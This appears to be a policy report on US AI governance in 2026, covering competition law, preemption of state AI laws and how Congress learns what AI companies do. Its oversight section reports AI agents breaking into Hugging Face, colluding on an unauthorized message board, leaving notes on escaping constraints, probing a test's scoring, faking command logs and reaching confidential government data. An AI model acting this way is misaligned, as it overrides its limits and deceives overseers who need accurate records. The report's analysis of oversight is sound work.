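Common ownership might also weaken competition. An owner of half of every large developer gains little when one of them takes customers from another. The commission would have a duty to promote fair competition, but it would also vote the shares of companies whose combined profits paid for the dividend. Common ownership could help with safety, though, because the owner could ask all the developers to slow down together.

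Under the bill, companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days after enactment to separate them. Google could hardly do that in time, since it uses the same data centers and many of the same engineers for both. Shareholders would probably sue, arguing that the tax was an unconstitutional seizure of property. The bill has almost no chance of passing, but public stakes have supporters in both parties.

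### Computers for researchers

Congress could also fund an alternative to the companies. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) provides computing power and data to researchers who could not otherwise afford them. In mid-2025 it was a small pilot at the National Science Foundation. The CREATE AI Act, which Rep. Don Beyer's office lists among the bills he leads, would make NAIRR permanent. California has a similar plan for public computing.

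A resource like this would reduce the companies' control over knowledge about AI. University researchers could test whether a published safety method works or whether a company's claims about its model are true. Legislatures could call more expert witnesses who did not depend on a developer for their careers or computers. According to Ramzanali, even the largest American universities cannot currently afford what frontier research requires.

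Federal spending at anything near current levels would not create a public rival to OpenAI. The federal government put about $3 billion into AI research and development across all agencies in the 2024 fiscal year. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single company must spend $10 billion over three years to count as "very large", which is slightly more per year than the government's total. Some people recommend that the government spend ten times as much as it does now. That would fund a serious public program, though researchers would still have to share the money among many projects.

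The government would also need to decide where to get the computers. If it rented them from Amazon or Microsoft, it would be paying the companies whose power it wanted to balance. A president who controlled the agency could also deny computing time to a university that had embarrassed him. A statute with long-term funding and a peer-reviewed process for allocating that time would make this harder.

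### Competition law

Ramzanali compares cloud companies with the railroads of the late 19th century. By 1900 six railroads had captured 90 percent of the market for anthracite, a hard coal that was then an important fuel. An independent mine had to ship its coal with a railroad that also sold coal. In 1906 Congress passed the Hepburn Act, which required railroads to give up their coal holdings. Congress later kept railroads out of steamboats and trucking.

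Jayapal's split between infrastructure and models follows the same logic. The railroad case also shows why the missing definitions matter. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that the 1906 law let a railroad carry coal from a mining company whose stock it owned, so a railroad could keep much of its connection to a mine by changing the legal form of its ownership. A ban on cross-equity stakes, like the one in Jayapal's framework, would close that particular gap.

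Congress could adapt existing bills. In 2021 Jayapal introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that created a conflict of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it along with several other competition bills, but it did not become law. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, later told a Senate subcommittee that he supported three milder policies from that package.

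Applied to AI, Tan's first policy would require a dominant company to let other firms' software connect to its services. The second, interoperability, would require its products to work with competitors', so that a customer could change models without rebuilding everything. A rule against self-preferencing would stop a cloud company from giving its own model better terms than a rival's.

These rules would be less disruptive than a breakup but harder to enforce. A cloud company could favor its own AI model and claim that it had run out of chips, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. A breakup would remove the incentive to do this because the cloud company would no longer own a model to favor.

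Competition law has an important advantage over a charter because it doesn't depend entirely on the president. States and injured companies can sue under existing federal antitrust laws even if the Justice Department does nothing. But those laws don't forbid a company from becoming dominant by having a better product. If one developer automated its own research and outpaced every rival, it might gain the kind of power that Forethought worries about without breaking antitrust law.

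### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

*Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (Bolt, 2026) warns that regulation could cement Big Tech's dominance. The concern is reasonable because many compliance costs do not depend much on a company's size. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes duties in the June draft to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and to obtain a form of outside audit. A company with one model would need both whether it has a million customers or a billion.

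Most of the bills try to deal with this by exempting small companies, but they draw the line in very different places.

| Proposal | Which companies it covers |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Duties increase at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and again at $5 billion and $10 billion |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At first, companies with at least $500 million a year from the technology and systems that cost over $100 million in computing |
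| Sanders's public stake | Companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales |
| National AI Charter Act framework | Every AI company, with approval by Congress from $1 billion in value |

If following the FRONTIER Act cost every large developer $30 million a year (an illustrative figure), a company just over the "large" threshold, which spends about $333 million a year on AI, would spend 9 percent of that on compliance. For a company just over the "very large" threshold, the share would be 0.9 percent. A start-up that builds an application on someone else's model would pay nothing directly.

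On these numbers, the typical start-up avoids the burden, which falls on medium-sized developers, the companies most likely to challenge the leaders. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by putting heavier duties on the very large developers, and Congress could reduce it further by paying to audit each company's first frontier model.

Even so, compliance costs are unlikely to be the main barrier to new companies, and cheaper computing would help competition more than lighter audits would. A developer that has already spent $1 billion on AI can probably find $30 million for safety, and a company that cannot raise the $1 billion never gets far enough to need an audit.

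The evidence is mixed on whether regulation protects large AI companies, though critics sometimes treat the companies' support for it as proof that it does. Anthropic drafted a bill that would impose duties on companies like itself, and it may think it could bear them more easily than a smaller rival could. But the industry group NetChoice fought the audits in the June draft, which suggests that the biggest firms did not see them mainly as protection.

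Researchers can't measure how a federal frontier-AI law affects competition until Congress passes one. They could then check whether developers keep their spending just below a threshold, or sell themselves to a larger company when they reach it. Companies would have an especially strong reason to stay below Sanders's threshold, because one whose sales rose from $199 million to $200 million would have to give up half its stock.

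The objection is strongest against Jayapal's framework, which has no exemption for small companies. A five-person start-up might need a charter, a safety officer and a board with three specified members before selling anything. Adding a size threshold would sacrifice little of what she wants, since the companies whose power worries her are very large.

### Are a few large developers easier to supervise?

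Some people would accept a concentrated industry because it makes safety rules easier to enforce. An agency with 200 good inspectors could assign 40 to each of five companies, but only two to each of a hundred. It could also get five chief executives in one room to agree to slow down. And if a hundred developers had models that could help someone make a biological weapon, everyone's safety would depend on the least careful developer.

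Competition can also make companies less careful. The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal describes the leading AI companies as locked in a dangerous race to the bottom. Under her proposal, the government would test high-risk systems before release, so that a company could not gain by skipping the tests. Without that testing, breaking up the companies could add competitors and make the race worse.

But even if regulators can easily inspect five companies, they may find it hard to punish them. If hospitals, banks and the army all depend on one developer, a regulator will hesitate to shut it down, much as governments rescued the largest banks in 2008 because they feared letting them fail. The developer can also hire away the inspectors and fund campaigns against legislators who want to restrain it.

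Having fewer AI companies would also change what happens when one refuses the government. If Anthropic had been the Pentagon's only possible supplier, its refusal would have been a real obstacle, but officials would have pushed it much harder to give in.

Congress could regulate each part of the industry differently. It could limit how many companies may handle the most dangerous capabilities while still preventing cloud providers from favoring their own models or owning the developers that depend on them. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold already concentrates supervision on the strongest models, but it does not address who owns the computers.

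## Should Congress override state AI laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier models, but Congress has not. Most federal proposals so far would have overridden those state laws at least in part. I think there is a reasonable case for a single national standard, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would cancel some duties under state law without replacing them.

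Preemption affects who holds power over AI because it determines whether fifty legislatures or one government can make the rules. A president cannot fire a governor or a state attorney general, so a state law can still be enforced when the federal regulator is weak or partisan. A company that wants looser rules also has to persuade several legislatures instead of one. But state laws do little to limit a president's own use of AI, because the Constitution largely prevents states from regulating federal agencies.

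### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

House Republicans made the first serious attempt to override state AI laws with a clause in the 2025 budget bill. The original clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems (quoted in Hung, 2026). It would have covered rules for software that screens job applicants as well as for frontier models, and it offered no federal standard to replace them.

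Senators tried a five-year version, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. By November Republicans were circulating new preemption language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out.

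Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

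A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but pressure can still lead states to change their laws. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado's governor already had doubts about the 2024 act when he signed it.

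In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", and the bill failed (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

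Meanwhile, the proposals in Congress became narrower. The three-year override in Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft applied only to state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would override. The document described the three states' frontier AI laws as "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

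It is also hard to separate developing a model from using it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of a chatbot law that requires changes to how a company trains or tests the underlying model. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court.

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, narrowed the override to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It also expressly protects state rules on child safety and on how state agencies buy AI. According to Capitol Releases, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. But the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit, so the narrower override would be permanent.

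The Senate negotiators wanted an override too. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a plan to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain dangers, such as someone using a model to design a biological weapon. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz said a committee could not take up the bill before the election.

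After that election, Trahan changed her position. On 19 November she published an outline that would preserve any state law that is more protective than the federal one. Her outline would make federal law a floor, while the FRONTIER Act as introduced sets a ceiling on the three subjects it covers. Ted Lieu is drafting a separate bill with a floor and would reject a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that at the start of December, Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's change and nobody outside the negotiations had seen a new bill text.

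### What the three states require

The state laws closely resemble one another. They use the same 10²⁶-operation threshold as the FRONTIER Act and reserve the heaviest duties for large developers, generally those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois had not yet signed SB 315 when the June draft came out, but the bill has since become law. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison.

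| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Outside audits of large developers | Not required | Not required | Required |
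| Whistleblower protections in the law | Yes | None of its own | Yes |
| Filings with the state about ownership | Not required | Required | Required |

The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois bar developers from punishing covered employees who report dangers. Developers must also tell those employees their rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously within the company. California's SB 53 also started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the state would have to fund.

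California added two laws about AI auditors in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Rules that apply only to auditors might survive the FRONTIER Act, which bars states from imposing new obligations on developers.

The three frontier laws mostly require companies to write down their safety practices and report serious failures. Illinois also requires an outsider to check the companies. None of the three laws includes an emergency power like the one the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce.

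### The case for one national standard

The usual argument for overriding state laws is that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, doubting that companies could "really survive" fifty frameworks.

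The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the calculation rests on the group's own assumptions.

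These figures cover all state AI laws, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models. Even if the estimate is right, an override aimed mainly at three similar laws would produce little of the saving. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, complained about laws that require companies to check ages but restrict the personal information they need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act would not override state rules on age checks.

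Frontier developers can manage the present differences between state laws. A company that has 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York can report to both within 72 hours. Real conflicts could arise later, for example if one state required developers to give auditors a copy of their model weights and another forbade it for security reasons. Only Congress could settle such a conflict nationwide, but it could do so without a general override of state AI laws.

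A better argument for preemption is that one state's rules can affect people elsewhere who had no vote on them. Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so they have a strong reason to follow the strictest large state's rules nationwide. If California made a company retrain its model, people in Ohio would get the retrained version without having voted for California's legislators. California also has unusual leverage because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. Leaving AI to the states could therefore concentrate power in one state's legislature. The present laws are a mild case, since Ohioans lose little when a company has to publish a safety plan.

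Fiefia accepts part of the argument. He told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states continue to handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud. The FRONTIER Act divides responsibility in much the same way, so it would void the core of his own bill. His positions are consistent if he wants states to deal with catastrophic risks only until Congress passes its own law.

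### What an override could leave uncovered

The main argument against an override is that Congress has no law of its own for frontier developers. The White House accord is voluntary, so the state laws are the only binding rules written specifically for them. Some conservatives agree. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told NPR that red states had been holding tech companies to account while Congress "essentially fiddled".

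The FRONTIER Act would only partly resolve this objection, because its override of state laws would begin before some of the federal duties. Under the U.S. House text, large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor, but the override has no such delay. For up to a year, states could not enforce their own rules on plans and audits, and the federal ones would not yet apply. Congress could fix this by delaying the override until the federal duties start.

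The override would also protect some companies from state duties that the bill does not replace. The federal reporting duty would apply only to frontier models, but the bill would bar states from requiring developers to report safety incidents involving any model, frontier or not. If a smaller model escaped its developer's control, neither the FRONTIER Act nor state law would require a report.

The executive could widen the gap. The new Under Secretary could raise the $1 billion spending threshold above which developers need an annual audit, and states could not require audits of the developers this exempted. The bill ties the threshold to catastrophic risk, so a court could overturn an indefensible increase, but only if someone sued. The Under Secretary could also be slow to license the organizations that must assess the very largest developers, and states could not step in then either.

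The clause bars "new substantive obligations", so a state might argue that it does not cover duties already in the state's statute. That argument would probably fail, because the clause also forbids states to enforce such obligations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says it is aimed at the three existing laws. The whistleblower protections and CalCompute would probably survive, since neither falls under the three subjects.

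The sponsors did give states a role in enforcement. State attorneys general who opt in could sue developers for breaking the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This is a useful check on a president whose own officials don't enforce the rules. But under the rules for the largest developers, a state's case would have to wait if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violation. It could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. A Justice Department friendly to the company could presumably take over the dispute and settle it for a small penalty.

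### One developer under a floor and a ceiling

Suppose a software company had $600 million in revenue last year, has spent $900 million on AI over the past three years, and has trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would be a large developer under Illinois's SB 315 because of its revenue, but an ordinary frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act because it has spent less than $1 billion on AI.

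The table assumes that the federal duties have started and that Trahan changes only the preemption clause.

| Duty | Illinois law alone | With a federal ceiling | With a federal floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a plan for catastrophic risks | Yes | No | Yes, under Illinois law |
| Pay for an outside audit | Yes | No | Yes, under Illinois law |
| Report a loss of control that hurts nobody | Probably not | Yes | Yes, under federal law |
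| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Probably still yes, under Illinois law | Yes, under Illinois law |

With a ceiling, this company would still have to publish a report on its model's capabilities and risks at release, but no outsider would audit its safety practices. The federal bill does better in the third row. State laws generally count a loss of control as an incident only if it causes actual harm, while the FRONTIER Act would count it even without harm. An escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in would be much easier to overlook under the state definition.

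If the company had spent $1.5 billion instead, a ceiling would look considerably better. The company would need a federal plan and an annual federal audit in place of the Illinois ones, so the public would probably lose little and the company would avoid doing similar work twice. A floor might leave it with two audits, but Congress could avoid this by letting one audit count for both governments if it met the stricter standard. California's SB 53 already takes a similar approach to incident reports, allowing the state to accept a federal rule that is roughly as strict as its own.

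A federal floor would also need a way to decide which law is more protective. Penalties, for example, are hard to compare. Under the federal bill, a developer could be fined up to $10 million for a violation lasting ten days. Illinois could fine a repeat offender up to $3 million per violation, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state's law does not clearly cap daily fines for a continuing violation, so either law could turn out to be stricter. If courts compared the laws provision by provision, the stricter version of each duty would survive. If they compared whole laws, Illinois could lose its audit requirement because its reporting rules were weaker.

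Congress should let the courts decide whether a state AI law is less protective than federal law. If an agency decided, a president who disliked California's law could have an appointee declare it less protective, which would achieve by regulation much of what Trump could not do by executive order.

National Law Review expects preemption by Congress to become far less likely once Democrats control both chambers. A federal minimum standard may not pass either, since Trump could veto it and his administration wants a "minimally burdensome national standard". State laws would then stay in place, and more may follow, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. If those states copied Illinois's law and each changed a few details, frontier developers could face much more of the patchwork that companies complain about.

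## How can legislators find out what AI companies and agencies are doing?

All the state and federal rules described so far work only if someone outside the company or agency learns that something has gone wrong. In 2026, Congress mostly learned about AI incidents after companies chose to publish them. Members wrote many letters asking for more information, but no law required the companies to answer. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents, but their committees have few people who could tell whether the documents were complete.

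### What Congress cannot see

Outsiders know least about the models that companies use only internally. OpenAI has said that the July attack on Hugging Face was carried out mainly by a research model it never meant to release. Nobody outside OpenAI can buy that model and test it, so legislators depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

AI companies sometimes don't know what their own systems are doing. OpenAI didn't know for roughly a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, as members of Congress pointed out in a letter described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

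Civilian agencies publish lists of their AI systems, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, counts more than 3,600 civilian uses, several hundred of them "high-impact." Suppliers may know little more than Congress does, because their contracts often forbid them to keep usage data. If a committee asked OpenAI about a classified surveillance program, the company might truthfully answer that it had no records.

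Deals between officials and companies can be just as hard to see. In the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators objected that the Commerce Department and Anthropic had settled their June dispute over Claude "outside of public view." They accepted that the department might have had real security concerns but warned that opaque and unpredictable decisions could do wider harm.

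### Briefings and testimony

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic was then withholding one of those models, Mythos Preview, from the public. The staff heard about a dangerous capability before most people could use it, which is an advantage of staying on good terms with the companies.

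A company that briefs legislators voluntarily chooses the subject and the speaker. Lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime even when the speaker isn't under oath, but leaving something out usually isn't a crime.

Executives can also decline to appear. In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, turned down Senator Elizabeth Warren's invitation to appear before her committee, when only the minority was pressing him. He testified there in December, once the committee's Republican chairman also wanted answers.

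### Letters

Twenty-nine House Democrats sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 23 questions about the Hugging Face incident on 10 August and gave him two weeks to answer. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), is a good guide to what Congress did not know. The signers asked how many times in the past year an internal model had gone beyond its authorized limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to any government. They also asked which company systems would let a model influence the training of a later one. That question was about rogue AI, but an executive who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty in future models might use the same systems.

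Some of the questions came from Reuters reports that monitoring was disconnected during earlier tests, and that an agent had left notes on how other agents could escape OpenAI's constraints. Congress's own investigations had revealed none of the story. Hugging Face, Reuters and Britain's AI Security Institute had each revealed part of it, so the technology site TNW overstated the problem when it complained that every fact Congress was asking about had arrived "in a blog post from the company that caused it."

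Casar's group sent Anthropic a similar letter, and he later complained that the two companies had not answered most of his questions. Nineteen members also asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with both chief executives. Johnson's spokesman did not respond to requests for comment, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*.

Bernie Sanders wrote the same day to Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, but he wanted a pause in AI development more than information. He quoted each company's past promise to stop if its models became too dangerous and told them, "That moment is here." He wrote that the Senate would act if they did not. IBTimes UK's *Sanders Warns AI Bosses To 'Stand by Your Words'* described the pressure as political rather than legal. A senator can embarrass a company by quoting its promise but cannot enforce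 that promise, and the company can rewrite it. Within a month, Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence.

Later requests covered more companies. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee asked the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI to provide, by 2 October, a full inventory of their models' attempts to access outside systems. The three mentioned an OpenAI agent that had reached confidential data on an Australian government health portal in June, and said that notice was not promptly given, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*.

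### Reporting within 48 hours

House Democratic committee leaders have also asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety and misalignment incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. These reports would keep Congress informed about new incidents, whereas the other letters mostly asked about the past. This is only a request, and National Law Review mentions no reply from the companies.

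The 48 hours would start when a company noticed the problem. OpenAI could have met that deadline in July and still not told Congress until roughly nine days after the break-in began. A developer that barely monitored its internal models would have very little to report, so any reporting rule would also need to require monitoring.

Congress would also need a safe way to receive the reports, because some would describe unfixed security flaws. A company could reasonably refuse to email such reports to dozens of offices.

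Members of Congress from both parties now want something stronger than requests. Ten of them, including both sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, wrote in September that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern." Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants mandatory reports, a power to investigate serious incidents and more information about how companies use models internally.

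If only an agency received such reports, the president could influence whether Congress heard about them. As Caputo explains, in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Sending a copy directly to the relevant committees, including their minority members, would avoid the president's influence over what Congress hears.

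### Hawley's investigation

Josh Hawley's inquiry looked more threatening to OpenAI because he belonged to the majority and chaired a Senate subcommittee. On 9 September he sent the company 16 detailed questions and asked for its policies, procedures and records on rogue AI by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. But OpenAI did not have to answer without a subpoena.

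OpenAI's spokesman publicly responded by pointing to the detailed report the company had already published, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. He gave the same answer to Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, who had asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models.

Two researchers from METR, an organization that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had also spent six days at OpenAI for an outside review. METR took no payment. The researchers found that more than 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers.

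This was far more than any letter from Congress had produced. But METR looked mainly at one week in July, and agents had been using unauthorized boards since May. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), Hawley complained that the reviewers could not query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it.

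Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. METR did not determine when the company learned of the misbehavior. Emails and internal messages from the weeks of the tests might show this, so Hawley's request for documents was probably more useful than another statement from Altman would have been.

Even complete logs might mislead a committee. METR found that AI agents had successfully faked which commands they ran in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, though it considered the faking small-scale. Still, investigators would have to compare the agents' transcripts with records that the agents could not change.

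### What a subpoena adds

A criminal case against a company that ignores a subpoena depends on the president's Justice Department, but a federal statute lets the Senate's own lawyers ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-ads website. He refused to comply, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue, and a judge ordered him to comply in August 2016.

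Ten months is a long time in AI, since a developer might have replaced the model in question by then. But the president could not have blocked the lawsuit.

That statute does not cover federal officials who refuse to comply on the government's behalf, so Congress can more easily force answers from OpenAI than from the Pentagon. A law that specifically requires disclosure helps with agencies. Under export law, for example, the Commerce Department must give licensing information to the relevant committee when the committee's chair or senior minority member asks. Congress could write the same rule for the government's use of AI, with arrangements for classified material, so that a majority loyal to the president could not stop the minority from getting the information.

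Democrats have promised to use their new powers heavily. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked on election night that printing all the subpoenas would take whole new forests. Democrats plan to investigate subjects including companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools.

US House members haven't agreed on who should investigate. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Without a single panel, several committees might make overlapping demands of a company, and each might develop little expertise.

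Lawyers are preparing AI companies for congressional hearings. The National Law Review advises developers to catalog their incidents and to review "document retention and privilege protocols" before the hearings start. Cataloging incidents should leave better records for Congress to find, but reviewing the protocols might lead companies to write less down or to put their lawyers in charge of what they do write.

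### Employees who speak up

A committee needs to know what to ask for, and often only employees can tell it. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. His warning got lawmakers' attention, but it was mostly a judgment about the companies' priorities. An employee with evidence of a specific hidden incident would have more to lose by speaking.

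The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in the Senate in May 2025 with support from both parties. These workers could report to a regulator, Congress or a manager. A company that punished them for reporting might have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages.

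The part about dangers is important because there are few laws on AI to violate. For example, an engineer who found a secret loyalty in a model could argue that it endangered national security even if no law forbade it.

A worker would first complain to the Labor Department, which answers to the president. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the worker could sue the company in federal court. The bill would also override agreements that make employees give up these rights or take disputes to private arbitration.

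The whistleblower bill doesn't compel anyone to talk, and it doesn't help anyone who fears that no other AI company will hire them. Congress has not passed it. In a September letter, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and many other organizations still listed whistleblower protection among the measures that "deserve Congress's attention." Meanwhile, the protections in California and Illinois help some employees.

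### A caucus that can invite but not compel

On 19 November, Representatives George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus plans to bring together developers, technical experts and officials after a serious incident to brief members and suggest responses, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). It would also help members who do not sit on the committees that handle AI.

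A caucus is an informal group with no budget of its own. It cannot subpoena anyone, so a developer could decline its invitation. It has not yet had an incident to respond to.

The AI safety caucus could be more useful than it sounds because of its members. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) notes that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, as is Moran, despite the White House's opposition to regulation. The members also include Jim Himes and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrats on the Intelligence and Science committees. If a company refused to brief the caucus, Himes or Lofgren could take the question to a committee that can compel an answer.

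### Who would understand the answers?

Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* quotes Speaker Johnson as saying in September that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to write the rules. He concluded that Congress should regulate in partnership with them, though one could also conclude that it should hire more experts.

From the early 1970s, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote long studies of new technologies for members, under a board split evenly between the parties and the chambers. A new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995, and the House cut its committee staff by about a third that year. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could bring the office back by funding it. But the office's reports often took a year or more, which would be far too slow after an incident like July's.

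The Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service also help Congress find out what agencies and companies are doing. The GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019. It has a legal right to see most agency records, though its access to intelligence work is more limited, and it can mostly see private companies' records only if they are connected to federal money. The Congressional Research Service explains issues quickly but cannot demand documents from anyone. It is part of the Library of Congress, whose head the president appoints, and Trump dismissed the Librarian in 2025.

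None of these bodies could readily send someone to examine an internal model at OpenAI for six days, as METR did. Hiring a few engineers for the committees to share might help most, because they could advise on which logs to request and notice when some were missing. But Congress would have trouble matching what AI companies pay engineers.

### Could AI tools help Congress?

Caputo argues that AI could make it easier to understand what agencies do. A congressional office could use a model to explain technical material, identify the assumptions behind a decision and, with little effort, answer questions about a very large record. He would also require agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. A committee could then check, for example, whether an agency had described a system to Congress and later changed it without saying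 so.

This would help most when an agency hands over more documents than the minority's staff can read, such as 200,000 pages for three people. Caputo thinks current technology is good enough for the basic version, if Congress and the agencies test it in each field and add legal safeguards. He considers it more speculative that AI could verify whether an agency's decision was right.

An AI model can only analyze documents a committee already has, so it would not replace a subpoena. It might detect that an agency's weekly reports skip a month, but it could not recover a conversation that nobody recorded. Staff would also have to check its findings against the original pages before a member accused an official of wrongdoing.

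If Congress used an AI model to review documents, it would probably have to get the model from one of the companies it wants to investigate. Bias in favor of the model's developer, whether by accident or by design, could be hard to detect. Committees could give the same documents to models from rival developers and closely examine where the results differ, though this would miss any errors the models share.

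## How have parliaments outside the United States treated the question?

Most of the companies that build the strongest AI models are American, so Congress can regulate them, while other parliaments mostly deal with companies based abroad. The European Parliament helped pass a binding law on general-purpose models. Legislators in Britain, Australia and Canada have held debates and inquiries but have not passed a comparable law. They seem to have worried more about foreign companies and about AI escaping human control than about how their own prime ministers might use it.

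### The European Parliament and the Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and included no rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for their developers. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models themselves and preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect young European AI companies. The Parliament won binding rules in the deal that December, although the strictest ones apply to fewer models than it had wanted.

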